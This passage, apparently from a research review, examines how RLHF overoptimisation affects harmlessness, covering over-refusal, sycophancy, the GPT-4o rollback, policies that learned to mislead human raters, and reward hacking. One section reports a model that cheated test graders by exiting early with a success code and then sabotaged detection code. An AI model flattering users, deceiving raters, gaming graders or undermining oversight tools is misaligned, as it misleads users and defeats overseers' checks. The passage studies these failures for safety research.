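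Harmlessness can fall substantially with too much training if it requires good judgement about which requests are dangerous, as well as avoiding harmful answers. A policy that refuses most safe prompts has lost that judgement, even if it never gives a harmful answer. Over-refusal can therefore start to worsen while harmful output is still decreasing.

Combining safety and compliance into one score can hide excessive refusal. Kim and Kumar use the root mean square of the two, on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy that refuses everything would score 1 for safety and 0 for compliance, giving a combined score of 0.71, slightly higher than that of a policy with 0.7 on both.

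## What happens to harmlessness when the reward is for something else?

Training makes a policy more harmful if the reward is higher for harmful responses, whatever the developers meant the reward to measure. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, policies trained only to be helpful became more harmful as training went on. In later experiments, training with rewards based on human approval had mixed effects on flattery, and in some cases it made policies better at persuading people of wrong answers.

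### When an unrelated reward affects harmlessness

Suppose optimisation takes the ideal form described earlier, in which each response's initial probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(wr). Here r is the reward and w = 1/λ is the strength of optimisation. If p is the probability of a harmful response to some prompt, differentiating with respect to w gives

$$\frac{dp}{dw} = p(1-p)\left(\bar r_{\text{harmful}} - \bar r_{\text{safe}}\right)$$

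where the two averages are the mean rewards of harmful and safe responses under the current policy. Only the gap between them matters. If harmful responses start at 1% and always score one point more than safe ones, their share grows as follows.

| Strength of optimisation, w | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 80% |

The rise is slow at first because p(1 − p) is small while harmful responses are rare. A developer who tested only an early checkpoint could easily miss it.

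If the gap is zero, harmlessness was never rewarded, so it depends on how the initial policy already behaved. The formula predicts no change in this case, but real training alters weights that the model uses for many kinds of prompt, so harmlessness can still drift and the reward won't correct it.

If harmful responses score higher because people find them more useful or pleasant, training makes the policy less harmless, and a more accurate model of the same preferences wouldn't help. A more accurate reward would help when a policy causes harm by exploiting the reward, which means scoring well with responses that those same people would reject if they understood them.

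### Policies trained only for helpfulness

Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data favoured harmful responses, so a reward model trained on it alone usually scored the more harmful response higher. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict here because a plan for a bank robbery is more helpful than a refusal to the person who asked for one.

Adding harmlessness comparisons corrected the reward model. Bai and colleagues varied the share of these comparisons from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, keeping the total at 42,000. For the larger models, accuracy changed steeply near the two extremes and little in between, so a modest share of harmlessness data brought most of the benefit. Giving the harmlessness data more weight also reduced accuracy on helpfulness less in larger models. Multiplying the weight by ten lowered it by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model and 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter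 one.

The trained policies differed in the same way. Crowdworkers found the helpful-only policies far easier to provoke into harmful responses than the policies trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. Bai and colleagues' Elo scores for successive training snapshots measure only helpfulness, so they can't show when the two kinds of policy began to differ in harmlessness.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues did measure harmlessness at successive snapshots in *Constitutional AI*, using the two methods described earlier.

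| 52-billion-parameter policy | Harmlessness Elo late in training | Rated harmfulness during training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness only | Falls | Rises |
| Trained for helpfulness and harmlessness | Falls | Falls |

Both measures indicate that the helpful-only policy really did become less harmless, whereas the combined policy probably lost Elo points for being evasive. Marking down evasive responses probably also made the Elo gap between the two policies smaller than in the earlier paper, so the gap is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the helpful-only policy was.

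Both policies started from a pretrained model with no safety training, so the rise in harmfulness shows a policy learning to carry out dangerous requests along with ordinary ones. The results don't measure how quickly helpfulness training would undo refusals that a policy had already learned.

### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. This is mainly a failure of honesty, but it can also be a failure of harmlessness if the belief is dangerous.

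Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for the cause of sycophancy in human preference data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful or matched the user's views. They predicted the human choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy on new pairs. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

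Such data give a reward model reasons both for and against sycophancy, and optimisation had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from the training of Anthropic's Claude 2, which had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. They tracked these kinds of sycophancy:

- Feedback sycophancy is giving more favourable comments on a text when the user likes it.
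- Answer sycophancy is changing an answer to fit the user's guess.
- Mimicry sycophancy is repeating a user's mistake, such as attributing a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath.

When best-of-n sampling was used to choose from up to 32 responses by a helpful-only version of Claude 1.3, answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as n grew. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose. The opposite results for mimicry can't be attributed to the optimisation method alone, because the starting policies and training prompts also differed.

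Sharma and colleagues also made a less sycophantic version of the reward model by starting each conversation it scored with a request for truthful answers. Best-of-n with this version consistently gave less sycophantic responses than with the original. So even where sycophancy was falling, the original reward model was not penalising it as much as it could have.

For each of 266 common misconceptions, a harder test compared a persuasive response that agreed with the user against truthful ones. The reward model scored the sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access were also less reliable on harder misconceptions, so more labels from similar workers might not solve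 the problem.

The researchers had picked each sycophantic response as the best of 4,096 according to a related reward model, so these figures describe unusually persuasive falsehoods. They also ran best-of-4,096 on a policy prompted to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model still selected a sycophantic response about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

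Optimising for other reward models can reduce sycophancy. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports that best-of-n with Starling-RM, an open reward model trained on AI-generated preferences, clearly reduced feedback sycophancy as n grew. Reinforcement learning against the same model increased sycophancy slightly. The researchers present the best-of-n result as contradicting Sharma and colleagues, but the disagreement is narrow because best-of-n also lowered two kinds of sycophancy in that earlier work.

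Some sycophancy comes from earlier stages of training. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. The evidence on pretrained models conflicts. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), one group found sycophancy in such models in 2023, but a test of OpenAI's pretrained models did not reproduce the finding. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports higher sycophancy scores for several supervised training datasets than for two of the preference datasets. The highest of these scores are for mathematics problems, which are unlikely to contain flattery, so the measure may be detecting something broader, such as a cooperative tone.

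### Raters persuaded of wrong answers

People's approval of a model's work can keep rising even when the work isn't getting better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers. They used PPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write short programs.

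For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they gave a reward when a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Reviewers in a pilot study had often relied on a few simple tests of their own.

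The researchers then recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to check each answer, and 10 programmers, who had ten minutes to check each piece of code. The table compares their judgements of the model's work from before and after PPO. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Mistaken judgements | Wrong outputs judged correct |
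|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. With the task-specific reward model, the reviewers ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they hadn't become careless.

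Wen and colleagues found that the trained policy invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, so reviewers had to rely on tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the reviewer's first test.

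These policies were exploiting their rewards, because the reviewers wanted correct answers and were paid more for judging correctly. In a control experiment that supports this, Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, and the models became more accurate and misled people much less.

The result also makes human ratings a less reliable substitute for gold reward. In the summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, labellers could check a short summary against its source, and their approval eventually fell. Wen and colleagues' reviewers had a much harder task, and their approval rose although correctness did not. A curve based on hurried human ratings could therefore put the peak too late or miss it altogether. Wen and colleagues used small models and strict time limits, so the size of the effect may differ for newer models and more careful reviewers.

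### Mixed effects on other safety measures

Training on general preference data can improve one aspect of safety while another gets worse. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B on about 100,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They tested each model before this training, after supervised training on the preferred responses, and after PPO or DPO.

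| Measure | Average change over the whole process | Stage responsible for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to recognise immoral acts | 56.8% → 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | Supervised training, then further gains |
| Toxic language | Negligible | Slight rise, then a fall |
| Agreement with stereotypes | Up 150% | Supervised training |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | Down 25% | Supervised training |
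| Leaks of private information | Up 12% | PPO or DPO |

Most of the damage to bias and truthfulness came before any reward optimisation, so these results are weak evidence about overoptimisation. The leaks are better evidence. They occurred in a test where a user gave the model private information, stressed that it was confidential, and then asked for it. Li and colleagues suggest that comparisons favouring helpful responses made the models more inclined to comply.

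The stereotype and ethics results may have a common cause. The stereotype test asked models whether they agreed with biased statements, and counted "yes" as biased. The ethics test asked whether an act was against human morality, and every act in the test was, so "yes" was always correct. A model that learned to say yes more often would therefore look both more biased and more ethical. Li and colleagues suggest sycophancy as an explanation for the stereotype result, but the same tendency to agree could also account for some of the apparent gain in ethics.

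The fall in truthfulness may not extend to larger models. Li and colleagues expected similar trends above 7 billion parameters, but Bai and colleagues had already found that RLHF on the same kind of data improved large models' TruthfulQA scores, and that the benefit grew with model size.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

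The update combined several changes, including fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that each change looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that users' ratings can favour agreeable responses.

A small change in weighting can reverse the direction of training. Suppose sycophantic responses score 1 point less than others on the main signal but 2 points more on user ratings. Sycophancy then lowers the total reward by 0.2 points if ratings have 0.4 times the weight of the main signal, but raises it by 0.2 points if they have 0.6 times the weight. These numbers are illustrative because OpenAI did not publish its weights.

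The update passed OpenAI's offline evaluations, and users in a small comparison test liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The comparison test had the same bias as the new reward signal because both relied on what users liked at the time. The episode looks mostly like a trade of harmlessness for user approval. Users' ratings probably recorded accurately which responses pleased them, and a better model of those ratings would have had the same problem. However, OpenAI's account is an early assessment of its own mistake, and it doesn't isolate the effect of each change.

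### Exploiting a test grader

Developers also train models on programming tasks in which a program runs tests and gives the reward. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied the side effects of this training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either in extra training documents or in its prompt, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were known to be vulnerable to such cheats. One cheat was to end the program early with a success code, so that the tests appeared to have passed.

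The model learned to cheat on the tests, and its behaviour also got worse on unrelated tasks. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF afterwards made its behaviour acceptable in chat-like tests, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent.

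Cheating alone doesn't seem to have caused the wider misbehaviour. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of that misbehaviour disappeared. The researchers had chosen vulnerable tasks and told the model about the tricks, so the experiment shows what can follow from reward exploitation, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

A trick that passes a test grader earns the full reward at once, whereas a learned reward model's errors are often matters of degree, such as a small bonus for length or flattery, and can add up gradually. Once the policy finds a trick that works, solving the task properly earns no extra reward. If the initial policy uses the trick with probability p₀, using it every time requires a KL distance of at least log(1/p₀), which is 9.2 nats for a one-in-10,000 trick and 4.6 nats for a one-in-100 trick. Training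 documents that make the trick more likely before reinforcement learning can therefore shorten this distance considerably.

Developers can often find a trick that fools a grader by running hidden tests or reading the code, and then fix the grader. They have no equally definite way to tell whether a reward model overrates a reassuring answer. In Anthropic's experiment, though, the most worrying behaviour appeared outside the graded tasks, where hidden tests would not have revealed it.

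### Which studies measured KL distance?

Bai and colleagues measured KL distance during training, but they compared the harmlessness of helpful-only and combined policies using finished models. *Constitutional AI* plots harmlessness against training progress rather than KL distance. Wen and colleagues and Li and colleagues compare models before and after training, so their main results don't trace a curve. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update gives no KL distances.

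Sharma and colleagues report n for their best-of-n experiments. The usual formula gives a KL distance of at most 2.5 nats for n = 32 and 7.3 nats for n = 4,096, though the larger figure applies only to the policy prompted to be sycophantic. They also report their reinforcement learning results by training progress.

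## Does harmlessness fall earlier or later than general quality?

Whether harmlessness falls before or after general quality seems to depend on what the reward favours. In an experiment that rewarded helpfulness, harmlessness fell as training raised the helpfulness score. In experiments that rewarded refusals or safe answers, general ability usually fell first. But no published experiment appears to have optimised a policy against a learned reward model and tracked harmlessness and general quality with separate gold scores over a range of KL distances.

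### Three meanings of "earlier"

Harmlessness could fall earlier than quality in any of these senses:

- It peaks at a smaller KL distance.
- It returns to its starting level at a smaller KL distance.
- It has lost a larger share of its maximum gain at the same KL distance.

Under Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula, all of these give the same answer. Let x be d divided by its value at the peak. The share of the maximum gain that remains is then

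$$\frac{R(d)}{R(d^*)} = x\,(1 - \log x)$$

The coefficients α and β drop out, so every curve of this kind has the same shape relative to its peak. Gold reward returns to its starting value at x = e, where the KL distance is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. If harmlessness peaks before general quality, it also returns to its starting level first, and at any distance beyond both peaks it has lost a larger share of its peak gain.

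The answers can differ if quality and harmlessness follow different formulas. This is realistic, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a quadratic in d fitted their win rates about as well as the logarithmic formula. Suppose quality follows the logarithmic formula with α = 1 and β = 0.4, and harmlessness follows the quadratic formula, d(α − βd), with α = 0.8 and β = 0.08.

| Event | Quality (nats) | Harmlessness (nats) | Earlier |
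|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 20 | 25 | Quality |
| Half of the maximum gain lost | 93 | 73 | Harmlessness |
| Return to the starting level | 148 | 100 | Harmlessness |

A developer who compared only the peaks would conclude that quality falls first, although harmlessness is the first to lose most of its gain.

The comparison also depends on starting levels. If the initial policy already refuses 99% of harmful prompts and optimisation lowers that to 97%, harmlessness peaks at a KL distance of zero. Quality might rise by 20 points and then lose 15, so it peaks later but falls much further. The two declines can't be compared as shares of the maximum gain, because harmlessness never gained anything.

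### Two peaks behind one average

Suppose general quality and harmlessness both follow the reinforcement learning formula, with illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4 for general quality and α = 1.5 and β = 0.8 for harmlessness. The formula is linear in α and β, so an equal-weight average of the two curves follows the same formula with α = 1.25 and β = 0.6.

| KL distance (nats) | Quality | Harmlessness | Average |
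|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 5.8 | 1.56 | **1.92** | 1.74 |
| 8.7 | 1.67 | 1.87 | **1.77** |
| 20 | **1.79** | 1.34 | 1.57 |
| 42.5 | 1.63 | 0.00 | 0.82 |

Harmlessness peaks at 5.8 nats, the average at 8.7 and quality at 20. By the average's peak, harmlessness has lost only 2.5% of its maximum gain, but a developer who continued to the quality peak would lose 30% of it.

This result depends on the weights. If harmlessness makes up only a tenth of the average, perhaps because few test prompts are dangerous, the average peaks at 16 nats. By then harmlessness has lost 19% of its maximum gain.

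Other coefficients reverse the order. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, harmlessness peaks at 55 nats, well after quality. The equal-weight average then peaks at 31 nats, where quality is falling and harmlessness is still rising.

The average fits the formula perfectly in both cases, so we can't tell from a good fit to a combined gold score whether its two components peak at different points. How steeply a curve first rises is also a poor guide to where it peaks, because the peak depends on the ratio α/β. In the original example, lowering β for harmlessness from 0.8 to 0.6 would make the two peaks coincide.

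No one appears to have published a fit of this formula to a separate harmlessness score. Gao and colleagues used a single gold reward, so their coefficients can't be divided between harmlessness and general quality.

### Gold scores for each quality

Some later experiments also combine harmlessness with other qualities in a single score. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes a gold reward model trained on both a summarisation dataset and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons was 75.2%. A fall in that model's score could come from worse summaries, less helpful conversation or more harmful answers.

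*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports that accuracy, clarity and conciseness levelled off at different stages when researchers trained models for each one alone. The KL distance between models trained only for conciseness and those trained for accuracy or clarity also grew steadily. None of these objectives is harmlessness, but the result is a reason to doubt that one curve can describe every quality.

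*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) describes a way to get a separate gold score for safety. Two judge models score the policy's responses during reinforcement learning, but the reward doesn't use their scores. The primary judge scores all 76,800 responses in each run. The researchers then count the harmful responses that the training judge confidently passed as safe and divide this count in two ways.

Whether missed harm appears to rise or fall can depend on the denominator. Suppose that early in training, 100 of 1,000 responses to harmful prompts are harmful and the training judge misses 20 of them. Later, 20 of 1,000 are harmful and the judge misses 10. The share of harmful responses that the judge misses has risen from 20% to 50%, but missed harmful responses have fallen from 2% to 1% of all responses. The policy has become less harmful, and the remaining harm is harder for the training judge to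 detect.

These measures compare the first 50 training steps with a later period. They can show whether missed harm has grown, but they don't identify the KL distance at which harmlessness peaked.

### Safety after training on mathematics

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* plots safety and helpfulness rewards against KL distance, but for a different kind of training. The researchers first used reinforcement learning to make four Qwen2.5 models (3 to 32 billion parameters) and one Mistral model safer. They then trained these models on school mathematics problems, varying the learning rate, training length and method, and measured KL distance from the safety-trained models.

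Both rewards fell as KL distance grew, though larger models lost less. Most settings stayed within 0.3 nats per token, and safety declined within this range. Helpfulness dropped sharply in every model near 0.3 nats per token, which would be 60 nats over a 200-token response.

Safety appears to fall earlier, but the charts don't settle the question. Helpfulness was also declining before its collapse. The researchers divided helpfulness, but not safety, by each model's initial score, so the curves don't directly show which had lost the larger share of its initial score.

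The learning rate can also change the comparison. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a Mistral model on general instructions at ten times their usual learning rate. Safety ended slightly lower and KL distance slightly higher than at the usual rate, but helpfulness fell much further. Whether safety or helpfulness declines first may therefore depend on how the model was trained, not just on its KL distance.

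The models learned mathematics by imitating worked solutions, without a reward model, so they had no proxy reward to exploit. Both qualities declined from their starting levels, so the study shows forgetting rather than a peak under optimisation.

### Safety during training for helpfulness

Another experiment in the same paper is much closer to reward-model overoptimisation. The researchers took safety-trained Mistral models and trained them further with reinforcement learning on 15,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset. An open 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses.

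Responses became longer as training went on, including those to dangerous requests. Harmful answers became more detailed, and safety fell in every version of the model. The versions that gained slightly more helpfulness lost more safety.

This is direct evidence that a policy can lose harmlessness while gaining reward for helpfulness. It does not show that harmlessness falls before helpfulness does by an independent measure. The paper's other helpfulness scores come from the same reward model that supplied the reward here, so the helpfulness reported here is probably proxy reward too. A separate judge might have found that helpfulness had stopped improving.

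The researchers tuned the KL penalty so that the versions ended at roughly the same KL distance. This makes the comparison between versions fairer, but the results do not show how harmlessness and general quality change over a range of KL distances.

### When answer safety levels off first

The order was different in the first version of Kim and Kumar's training, which also rewarded harmful reasoning. Answer safety levelled off early, while helpfulness on harmless prompts kept falling. They attributed this to a shared KL budget.

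Kim and Kumar's later variants show that the decline depended on how they assigned the rewards. At first, every token in a response to a harmful prompt received credit for both the harmful reasoning and the safe answer. They then updated the model only on responses whose answers were not already fully safe. The reasoning became less harmful, although the reward was meant to encourage harmful reasoning, and helpfulness still declined.

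In the final version, they rewarded the reasoning tokens only for harmful exploration and the answer tokens only for safety. Answers were about equally safe in all three versions, but their charts show helpfulness declining only in the first two. Changing how rewards are assigned could therefore prevent the decline without making the answers less safe.

These experiments used learned rewards, with a moderation model scoring safety and a general reward model and GPT-5-mini together scoring helpfulness. But the training curves show those same scores, not independent gold rewards. Helpfulness, one proxy reward, fell while another part of the reward was still rising, which doesn't meet the usual definition of overoptimisation. The curves are also plotted against training steps rather than KL distance, and the experiments rewarded harmful reasoning, which few developers would do.

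### Longer training without more over-refusal

Over-refusal does not always get worse with more safety training. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B for ten epochs, including ordinary instructions to preserve general ability. They compared supervised refusal training, DPO and two versions of a method that combines refusal training with a loss that suppresses harmful responses.

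They followed the Gemma models through training using three tests:

- an attack that supplies the opening of a harmful answer
- HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning
- XSTest, a test for excessive refusals

Models gained most of their resistance to attack in the first epoch. General ability declined with longer training, most strongly under DPO, but over-refusal did not increase. The best combination of resistance and low over-refusal usually came at the end of training.

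The finished Gemma models complicate this account. DPO lowered HellaSwag accuracy from 53.6% to 47.8% and raised the XSTest refusal rate from 42.2% to 43.8%. One version of the new method raised the refusal rate to 44.0%. Over-refusal did not grow during longer training, so these small increases probably happened early.

Zhao and colleagues also give conflicting descriptions of general ability. In one passage they say it fell in the first epoch, then recovered and exceeded its original level. But in their results table, every trained Gemma model has a lower HellaSwag score than the original model. The evidence for a continuing decline is clearest for DPO.

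This training differs greatly from optimisation against a reward model, because the models learned from fixed examples and the charts measure training in epochs instead of KL distance. Zhao and colleagues did measure the finished models' KL distance on harmful prompts, and it was largest for the method most resistant to attack. A large KL distance on those prompts can therefore accompany better resistance.

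### A KL penalty that protects general ability

A reinforcement learning experiment with no reward model gives the clearest example of general ability falling while measured safety keeps rising. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rewarded responses in which the policy assigned high probability to the words it chose and had little uncertainty about alternatives. Safety-trained models tend to be more certain when refusing a harmful request than when complying, so this reward encouraged refusals.

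They then varied the strength of the KL penalty, λ. The table shows how often attempts to bypass the model's safety training failed.

| KL penalty, λ | Failed attacks | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93.6% | Not given |
| 0.005 | 98.3% | Best overall |
| 0.001 | 99.1% | Maintained |
| 0.0001 | 99.7% | Down 5.6 points on reasoning and 3.7 on programming |

General ability peaked at a smaller KL distance than resistance to attack, assuming that a weaker penalty let the policy move further, as one would expect. The last reduction in the penalty raised safety by only 0.6 percentage points and substantially reduced ability. Shen and colleagues don't report the KL distance for each setting, so the positions of the peaks are unknown.

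The apparent order also depends on how harmlessness is defined. During training of a Qwen model, mathematics scores rose, then declined as the policy became more cautious and sometimes refused harmless questions. Because a refused mathematics question counts as a wrong answer, some of the fall in general ability may have been over-refusal. If so, harmlessness in the broader sense, which includes answering harmless questions, was getting worse at the same time.

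### Safety that survives helpfulness training

Training order gives another indication of which quality is more fragile. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to carry out tasks with simulated tools. One task was to increase a patient's medication dose, but the instructions omitted the new dose. An untrained agent guessed, while a safety-trained agent asked for the missing information.

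Plaut used DPO to train the models for safety and then helpfulness, or in the opposite order. He measured how much of the initial safety gain survived by comparing the result with models trained for only one quality:

$$\text{safety retained} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

On average, models retained 84% of the safety gain after helpfulness training. They retained only 4–11% of the helpfulness gain after safety training, depending on the strength of DPO's KL constraint.

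These tests scored safety and helpfulness separately, and never used the same model to label the training data and judge the results. They therefore come closer to separate gold scores than the other experiments here. But they compare finished models, so they can't show where either score peaked.

Plaut also found a strong negative correlation between changes in safety and changes in helpfulness (R² = 0.77). Training for both at once produced another compromise between them, although the data included responses that did well on both. He could not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, which would make safety look more durable than it was. Safety in these tasks usually meant checking before acting, so the result may not apply to refusals in conversation.

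### Why harmlessness might fall first

If harmful prompts are rare and the reward slightly favours compliance, a policy can stop refusing them long before it has moved far enough to damage ordinary answers. A reward based on people's approval may also favour some harmful behaviour from the start, such as agreeing with a dangerous belief.

The reward model may also be less reliable on harmful prompts. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring responses. In its calculations, a proxy that made such errors looked acceptable at small KL distances, but the win rate collapsed as the distance grew. A proxy that ranked only the top 10% of responses correctly nearly reached the best possible win rate at moderate distances.

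This could put the two peaks at different KL distances. Restricting a policy to the fraction f of responses with the highest proxy rewards requires a KL distance of log(1/f). If the proxy is unreliable among the top 10% of responses to harmful prompts, the policy can produce only responses from that region at 2.3 nats. If the proxy is unreliable only among the top 1% of responses to ordinary prompts, this takes 4.6 nats. Errors on common responses can do damage at even smaller distances, as in Wahi's example.

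This difference is plausible because Anthropic's early data had too few skilful replies to dangerous requests, and because Bai and colleagues thought their policy was over-optimised for harmlessness but not yet for helpfulness.

### Why general quality might fall first

Reinforcement learning can directly reinforce only responses the policy produces during training. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) argues that safety training can therefore act as a buffer by making harmful responses too rare for later training to reinforce.

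Suppose training samples eight responses to each prompt. If 1% of responses to harmful prompts are harmful, about 8% of those prompts will produce at least one harmful response to reinforce. If only 0.01% are harmful, that falls to 0.08%, or about one prompt in 1,250. Qi and colleagues' experiment erased refusals in six updates by supplying harmful answers directly. Reward optimisation has to sample such answers first, which may explain why it need not erase refusals as quickly.

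To test whether the protection came from safety training or model size, the researchers ran the same training on the pretrained and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B. They concluded that safety training was responsible, but whether it helped or hurt depended on the design of the training environment.

Quality can also fall before harmlessness when a model becomes incoherent, since an incoherent answer can't provide much dangerous help. *Adversarial DPO* (2024) warns that pushing a policy too far from toxic responses may leave it producing text that is harmless but meaningless. In the experiments on forgetting, the measured harmfulness of a tamper-resistant Llama model dropped after mathematics training because its general ability had collapsed.

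Harmlessness could then fall before rising again as the policy loses the ability to answer anything. Gao and colleagues' formula allows only one peak, so it couldn't describe such a curve.

Harmlessness and general quality may also share causes. According to *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), reward models trained on harmlessness were better than helpfulness-trained ones at rejecting responses that looked helpful but were misleading or imprecise. The helpfulness-trained models were better at recognising when a safe request should be answered. Harmlessness data might therefore delay a fall in quality, and helpfulness data might delay over-refusal.

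### The observed orders compared

The experiments differ too much for a count of results to decide the order. "KL" in the table means KL distance.

| Experiment | Source of reward | Horizontal axis | Measures | Observed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, mathematics | None; worked solutions | KL per token | Safety and helpfulness rewards | Safety declines before helpfulness collapses |
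| Same paper, UltraFeedback | Learned reward for helpfulness | Training progress | Harmfulness test; probable proxy reward for helpfulness | Safety falls while helpfulness rises |
| Kim and Kumar | Learned safety and helpfulness rewards, plus a reward for harmful reasoning | Training steps | The training rewards | Helpfulness falls while answer safety stays level |
| Zhao and colleagues | None; fixed examples | Epochs | Attacks, excessive refusals and common-sense reasoning | General ability falls without growing over-refusal |
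| Shen and colleagues | The policy's own certainty | Strength of KL penalty | Attacks, reasoning and programming | General ability falls while resistance to attack rises |
| Plaut | None; fixed comparisons | Order of training stages | Separate judgements of safety and helpfulness | Safety survives better than helpfulness |

Only the UltraFeedback experiment optimised a policy against a learned reward model alone, and that reward was for helpfulness. A mixed reward could change the order in which harmlessness and quality fall. For example, if it consistently favoured safe answers, harmful answers could stay rare well beyond the quality peak.

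The same reward could cause over-refusal at a small KL distance if it also favours refusing safe prompts that look dangerous. Harmlessness would then fall before general quality if measured by over-refusal, but later or not at all if measured by harmful answers.

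## How much do reward-model ensembles help?

Reward-model ensembles usually raise gold reward and delay its fall, but they can't correct errors that all their members share. The main experiments measured general quality, so there is still little direct evidence on whether ensembles protect harmlessness.

### Three ways to combine scores

An ensemble is useful when its members make different mistakes. A response that one reward model overrates may get ordinary scores from the others, and the developer has to decide how to treat the disagreement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. For k reward models with scores r₁ to r_k, these are

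$$\text{mean: } \bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i \qquad \text{lowest: } \min_i r_i \qquad \text{penalised: } \bar r - \gamma\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

The last rule subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by a weight γ, so a response loses reward when the models' scores differ. Suppose four reward models score two responses, and one model scores padding much too highly.

| Response | Four scores | Mean | Lowest | Penalised (γ = 0.5) |
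|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 5, 1, 1, 1 | **2.0** | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Concise | 1.2, 1.5, 1.5, 1.8 | 1.5 | **1.2** | **1.5** |

When the scores are averaged, one faulty model is enough to make the padded response win. The lowest-score rule and the variance penalty both select the concise one, but they don't always agree. If the three lower scores for the padded response were 1.3 instead of 1, it would win under the lowest-score rule but still lose under the variance penalty.

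The lowest-score rule works only if the members use a common scale. The zero of each reward scale is arbitrary, so a reward model can score every response to some prompt ten points lower than the other members and still fit the data equally well. The lowest score on that prompt would then always come from that model, and the ensemble would behave like a single reward model. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

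### Ensembles under a synthetic gold reward

Coste and colleagues reused Gao and colleagues' synthetic design with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the gold reward came from AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model. They trained each ensemble's five proxies on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which affects the output layer's starting values and the order of the data. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels, as Dubois and colleagues had done.

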